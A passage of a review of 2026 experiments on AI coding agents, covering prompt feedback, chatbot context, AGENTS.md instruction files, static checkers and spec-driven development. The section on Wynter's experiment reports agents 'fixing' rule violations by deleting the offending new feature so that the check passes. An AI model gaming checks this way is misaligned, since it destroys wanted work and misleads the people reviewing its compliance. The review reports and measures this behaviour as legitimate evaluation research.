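| Original code | 1.28 | Not applicable |
| Basic prompt | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| General feedback | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Feedback naming the types of inefficiency | 1.12 | 0.385 |

Specific feedback cut warnings by 11.1% compared with the basic prompt, from 63 to about 56 over 50 functions, while general feedback cut them by about 3%. For efficiency, each rewritten function scored 1 if it improved on the original's processor and memory use, 0.5 if it tied and 0 if it did worse. Even the best prompt averaged less than 0.5, so the rewritten functions did worse than the originals more often than better.

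Tran and colleagues see the result as support for their view that the weaknesses of AI-written code come mostly from the set-up of early tools, not from hard limits of the models. The experiment partly supports this, since the agent improved when only the prompt changed. But about nine in ten of the warnings remained, so the set-up can explain most of them only if much better prompts exist.

The feedback concerned general C++ habits, so the experiment tests the coding-standards explanation more than the missing-context one. It measured the number of warnings, and nobody merged the functions or recorded whether a developer would have revised them.

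### Students with a better-informed chatbot

Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, followed code after it was committed. Third-semester computer science students spent four months building a web application in teams, using a GPT-4 chatbot. Of the 93 students who started, the researchers analysed 64 from 25 teams. They left out students who had sent fewer than ten prompts about the project and three who had used the chatbot far more than anyone else.

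The researchers randomly assigned the teams to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first had no additions. The second automatically received a description of the project task and the purpose the student had picked for the conversation, such as debugging. The third suggested follow-up questions and better prompts, and gave advice on how to ask. The researchers then sampled 50 conversations per group and searched the teams' repositories for code from them.

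| Measure | No additions | Context | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled conversations whose code students committed | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| Committed AI-written lines that students later changed | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| Average days until students changed the code | 18.7 | 8.7 | 20.2 |
| Students' rating of helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The students whose chatbot had context committed its code most often, changed it soonest and rated the chatbot least helpful. Wittig and colleagues think these students were probably dissatisfied with the code and felt less supported because they had to rework it after committing it. The researchers also suspect that the context was often wrong. Students picked a purpose for each conversation and couldn't change it partway through. In 69% of the context group's conversations that the researchers checked, at least one prompt didn't match the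 purpose. For example, a student who picked "code generation" and then asked what a line meant would still be using a chatbot set up to generate code.

Alternatively, the extra context may have moved some revisions from the chat window into the repository. If the answers looked more suitable, students may have committed code that the other groups would have rejected or fixed first. The total rework could then be the same in every group.

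The differences are also uncertain. The difference in timing could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference in committed code lost statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the difference in changed lines lost it when the researchers gave each block of code equal weight. Each group had only seven to nine teams, so one team's habits could move its group's average considerably.

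This only weakly tests the missing-context explanation, because the chatbot received the assignment and the student's purpose but none of the project's code. One student in the group without additions wrote that the chatbot reached its limits on concrete, project-specific matters, a limit that neither of the other versions would have removed.

### Do instruction files help?

Developers usually give an agent information about their project in an instruction file, most often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. The file may describe the project's structure, give build and test commands, and list style and design rules. Such files could supply both missing context and coding standards.

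In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four pairings of agent and model with and without instruction files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the real issues in SWE-bench. The projects in those tasks had no instruction files, so they also built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less famous Python projects whose developers had written them. In some runs, the agents worked with a file that a model had written after looking through the repository. The researchers used tests to check whether each agent had solved its task.

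| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | A model | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| The 12 smaller projects | A model | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| The 12 smaller projects | The project's developers | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | About +19% |

None of the files changed the success rate by more than chance could explain. The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But an instruction to run a named command is easy to follow, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents followed rules about naming or design as reliably.

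Files written by developers did better than files written by models, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). Nearly all the files from three of the four models contained an overview of the repository, which didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. The overviews can't fully explain the gap, because removing particular kinds of instruction from the model-written files didn't change the results. Using a stronger model to write the files didn't change them either. File length also made no significant difference, although developers are often told to keep such files under about 300 lines. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison had tested that advice.

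A likely reason is that a model writes the file from the repository, so it mostly repeats what an agent could find there. A developer can add something that isn't in any file, such as the Berlin box office's habit of naming both days for a late show. Consistent with this, Gloaguen and colleagues suggest omitting model-written files for now and putting into human-written ones only what the project's documentation doesn't already cover.

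By contrast, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that giving the agent an AGENTS.md file reduced its running time and output. They had Codex redo 124 small merged PRs from ten repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 16.6%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, though they read 50 of the results to check that the agent had made a real attempt. When Gloaguen and colleagues ran Codex with a closely related model, its average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task with the developers' files.

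The two may disagree because some context files save effort by steering agents away from wasted work, while others add effort by asking for extra checks. One of the projects Khatri (2026) tested in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, opshin, has an instruction file that warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it ran the suite 2.4 times, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The effect appeared only for Claude Code on this project, so it doesn't establish the cause.

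Khatri mainly tested whether the files make the code more correct. He ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, trying each task three times under each condition. Claude Code solved 53% of attempts with no file and 56% with the project's full file in its prompt. Codex solved 59% without the file and 57% with it. The experiment was small enough to miss a real benefit. Khatri estimated that it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

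Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative than the averages. He looked at attempts that failed only one to four tests, because one extra fact could have been enough to fix them, and found no failure that a fact in an instruction file would have fixed. In one, the task required a program to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri calls this a problem of skill, but it could also be missing context, if renewing early was a design decision that someone on the project would have known to mention. He then reran two of the near misses with the projects' real files, and neither passed reliably.

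These experiments provide little evidence about revision. The cinema's format_date would pass tests, and so would code that calls a purchase an "order" when the team says "booking". An instruction file could prevent both problems without raising the success rate. To measure revision, researchers would have to give the finished code to maintainers or follow it after the merge, and none did so in these three experiments.

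### Projects that wrote their rules down

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the upkeep of real code by studying 509 live open-source projects that had adopted coding agents. Of these, 273 had committed instruction files or other settings for AI tools and 236 had not. The study compared each group's changes after adoption with those in similar projects that hadn't adopted agents.

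Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them, even though the projects with files added more code. Complexity here is a score for how hard the code's branches are to follow. Warnings from an automatic checker rose by 24% in projects without the files and by 14% in projects with them.

The files may not have caused the difference. Projects that had them were better known, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55, and a team that writes down its rules for agents may also review code more strictly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified the projects at the end of the period, so some may have written their files only after adopting agents. When they added projects that had used other AI tools before agents, the gap in warnings nearly disappeared (23% against 20%). They present the result as a hypothesis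 to test. They measured the state of the code, not how often developers revised it.

### A checker in the agent's loop

A checker tests the finished code, so it doesn't depend on the agent remembering a rule while it works, as an instruction file does. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had a model write Python code, checked it with Pylint and Bandit (which looks for security problems), and gave the findings back to the model over several rounds. The code's quality improved substantially. The rules in those checkers are public and the same everywhere, so the result concerns general standards, not a project's own.

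Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested project-specific rules. She prepared 25 PRs for ten open-source projects and planted 31 defects in them, such as a command that lacked the test its project requires. Claude Code then tried to repair each PR. In some runs it worked alone and was told to review the change against the project's conventions. In others, a commercial checker called CodeAssure reported the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but not the code. Each model made 125 attempts in each set-up, and an attempt counted only if the repaired code also compiled and kept its new feature.

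| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker's findings | Cost per attempt alone | Cost per attempt with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

When the fault was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, the models working alone repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 attempts. When the fault broke a rule about the project's structure or process, they succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 attempts alone, and in 35 to 45 with the findings. This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that agents break project rules because they don't know them. A larger model didn't make up for not knowing the rules, since Fable 5.1 alone did no better than Sonnet 5.5 alone.

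But the findings contained both the rule and the place where the code broke it. An agent that knew every rule might still have overlooked the faulty line. Yu and colleagues' agents had the relevant design rules but no checker, and they still often broke one. This suggests that the location matters too, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A third group in Wynter's experiment, given the rules but not the locations, would have separated the two effects.

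Agents sometimes satisfied a rule by removing the feature that broke it. Suppose the cinema bans its services from printing messages to the screen, and the new email code does so. An agent can delete the email code, and a test that looks only for the violation would then pass. Fable 5.1 working alone removed the new feature in 44 of its 125 attempts. CodeAssure also warns the agent when a new file disappears. When Wynter switched that warning off, removals rose from 2 to 29 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 0 to 17 for Fable 5.1. A team that adds a checker without such a warning could end up with more deleted code and mistake it for better compliance.

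The checker also prevented unnecessary revisions. Wynter included five PRs with nothing wrong in them. Agents working alone usually edited the code anyway, while agents with the checker, which reported no problems, left it unchanged.

Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and her experiment tested the checker under favorable conditions. It detected all 31 defects, whereas nine free tools together detected 8. In an ordinary project, somebody would first have to turn the team's rules into automated checks, which is hardest for unwritten rules. The agents were also repairing planted faults in finished PRs, not writing features. Wynter didn't follow the code after the repairs, so her results suggest that the checker reduces corrections in review but don't show whether it reduces later revisions.

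### Writing down what the code should do

Writing clearer specifications is an obvious way to reduce trial-and-error prompting. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent first write a document that describes what the program should do, and the agent works from that document instead of a series of chat messages. If the cinema's developer had written that the seat picker must work on a phone and show which seats are side by side, the agent might have avoided two rounds of changes. She thought of those requirements only after she had seen a version, though. A specification can prevent revisions caused by forgetting to mention something, but it helps much less when the developer doesn't yet know what she wants.

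The evidence so far is thin. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues note in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) that most of it comes from companies that sell the tools. They interviewed 21 practitioners and examined specifications in 266 active public projects. Detailed instructions on how to build something may help the agent, but they go out of date as the code changes. The practitioners mostly checked the code against its specification when a change was finished, and rarely later. An outdated specification could cause revisions, because an agent that follows it will rebuild what the team has abandoned.

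*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that projects with better specifications had fewer bugs for their size. The correlation was weak (−0.183, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none), and careful teams may write both better specifications and better code. One interviewee described a team that had specified only the database, so the agent copied the database's structure into the rest of the program.

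A specification may also make revisions happen earlier without reducing their number. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project in which an agent refined its specification in 14 rounds, wrote the code, and then checked the code against the specification in 17 more. The process fixed 201 defects before a person first ran the program. Those corrections took work, but they wouldn't appear as later revisions of merged code. The project didn't include a comparison with an agent that started from a short prompt, so it's unclear whether the total amount of correction fell.

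### Do quality instructions last?

An agent prompted to write clean code may do so at first, but then make the code worse as requests accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems, each built up over three to eight requests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for more programming languages and more complicated searches. If it designs the first version only for Python, it has to rework the code to add the next language. Each request starts a new session, and the agent has only its own earlier code to build on.

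They measured verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, and structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the weight of all functions with more than ten paths, divided by the total weight. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 160, and eight small ones that each have 2 paths and 25 lines and weigh 10. Erosion is 160 / 240, or 67%. If the agent handles the next request by adding five paths and 21 lines to the big function, erosion rises to 74%. If it writes a separate function with 6 paths and 25 lines, erosion falls to 59%.

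Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. Prompts that asked for good quality made the first version cleaner, with up to about a third less verbosity, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without them, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per request. The code therefore stayed cleaner than it would have been, but the prompts also raised the cost of each request by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

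This experiment tests general standards under changing requirements. Of these experiments, it comes closest to the situation in which developers rework old code, because the agents had to change their own earlier work. But Orlanski and colleagues measured how tangled the code became, and didn't separate the lines an agent rewrote because its first design was poor from those it changed because the new request required it. The agents also had no human reviewers, who might have asked for a separate function before the big one grew.
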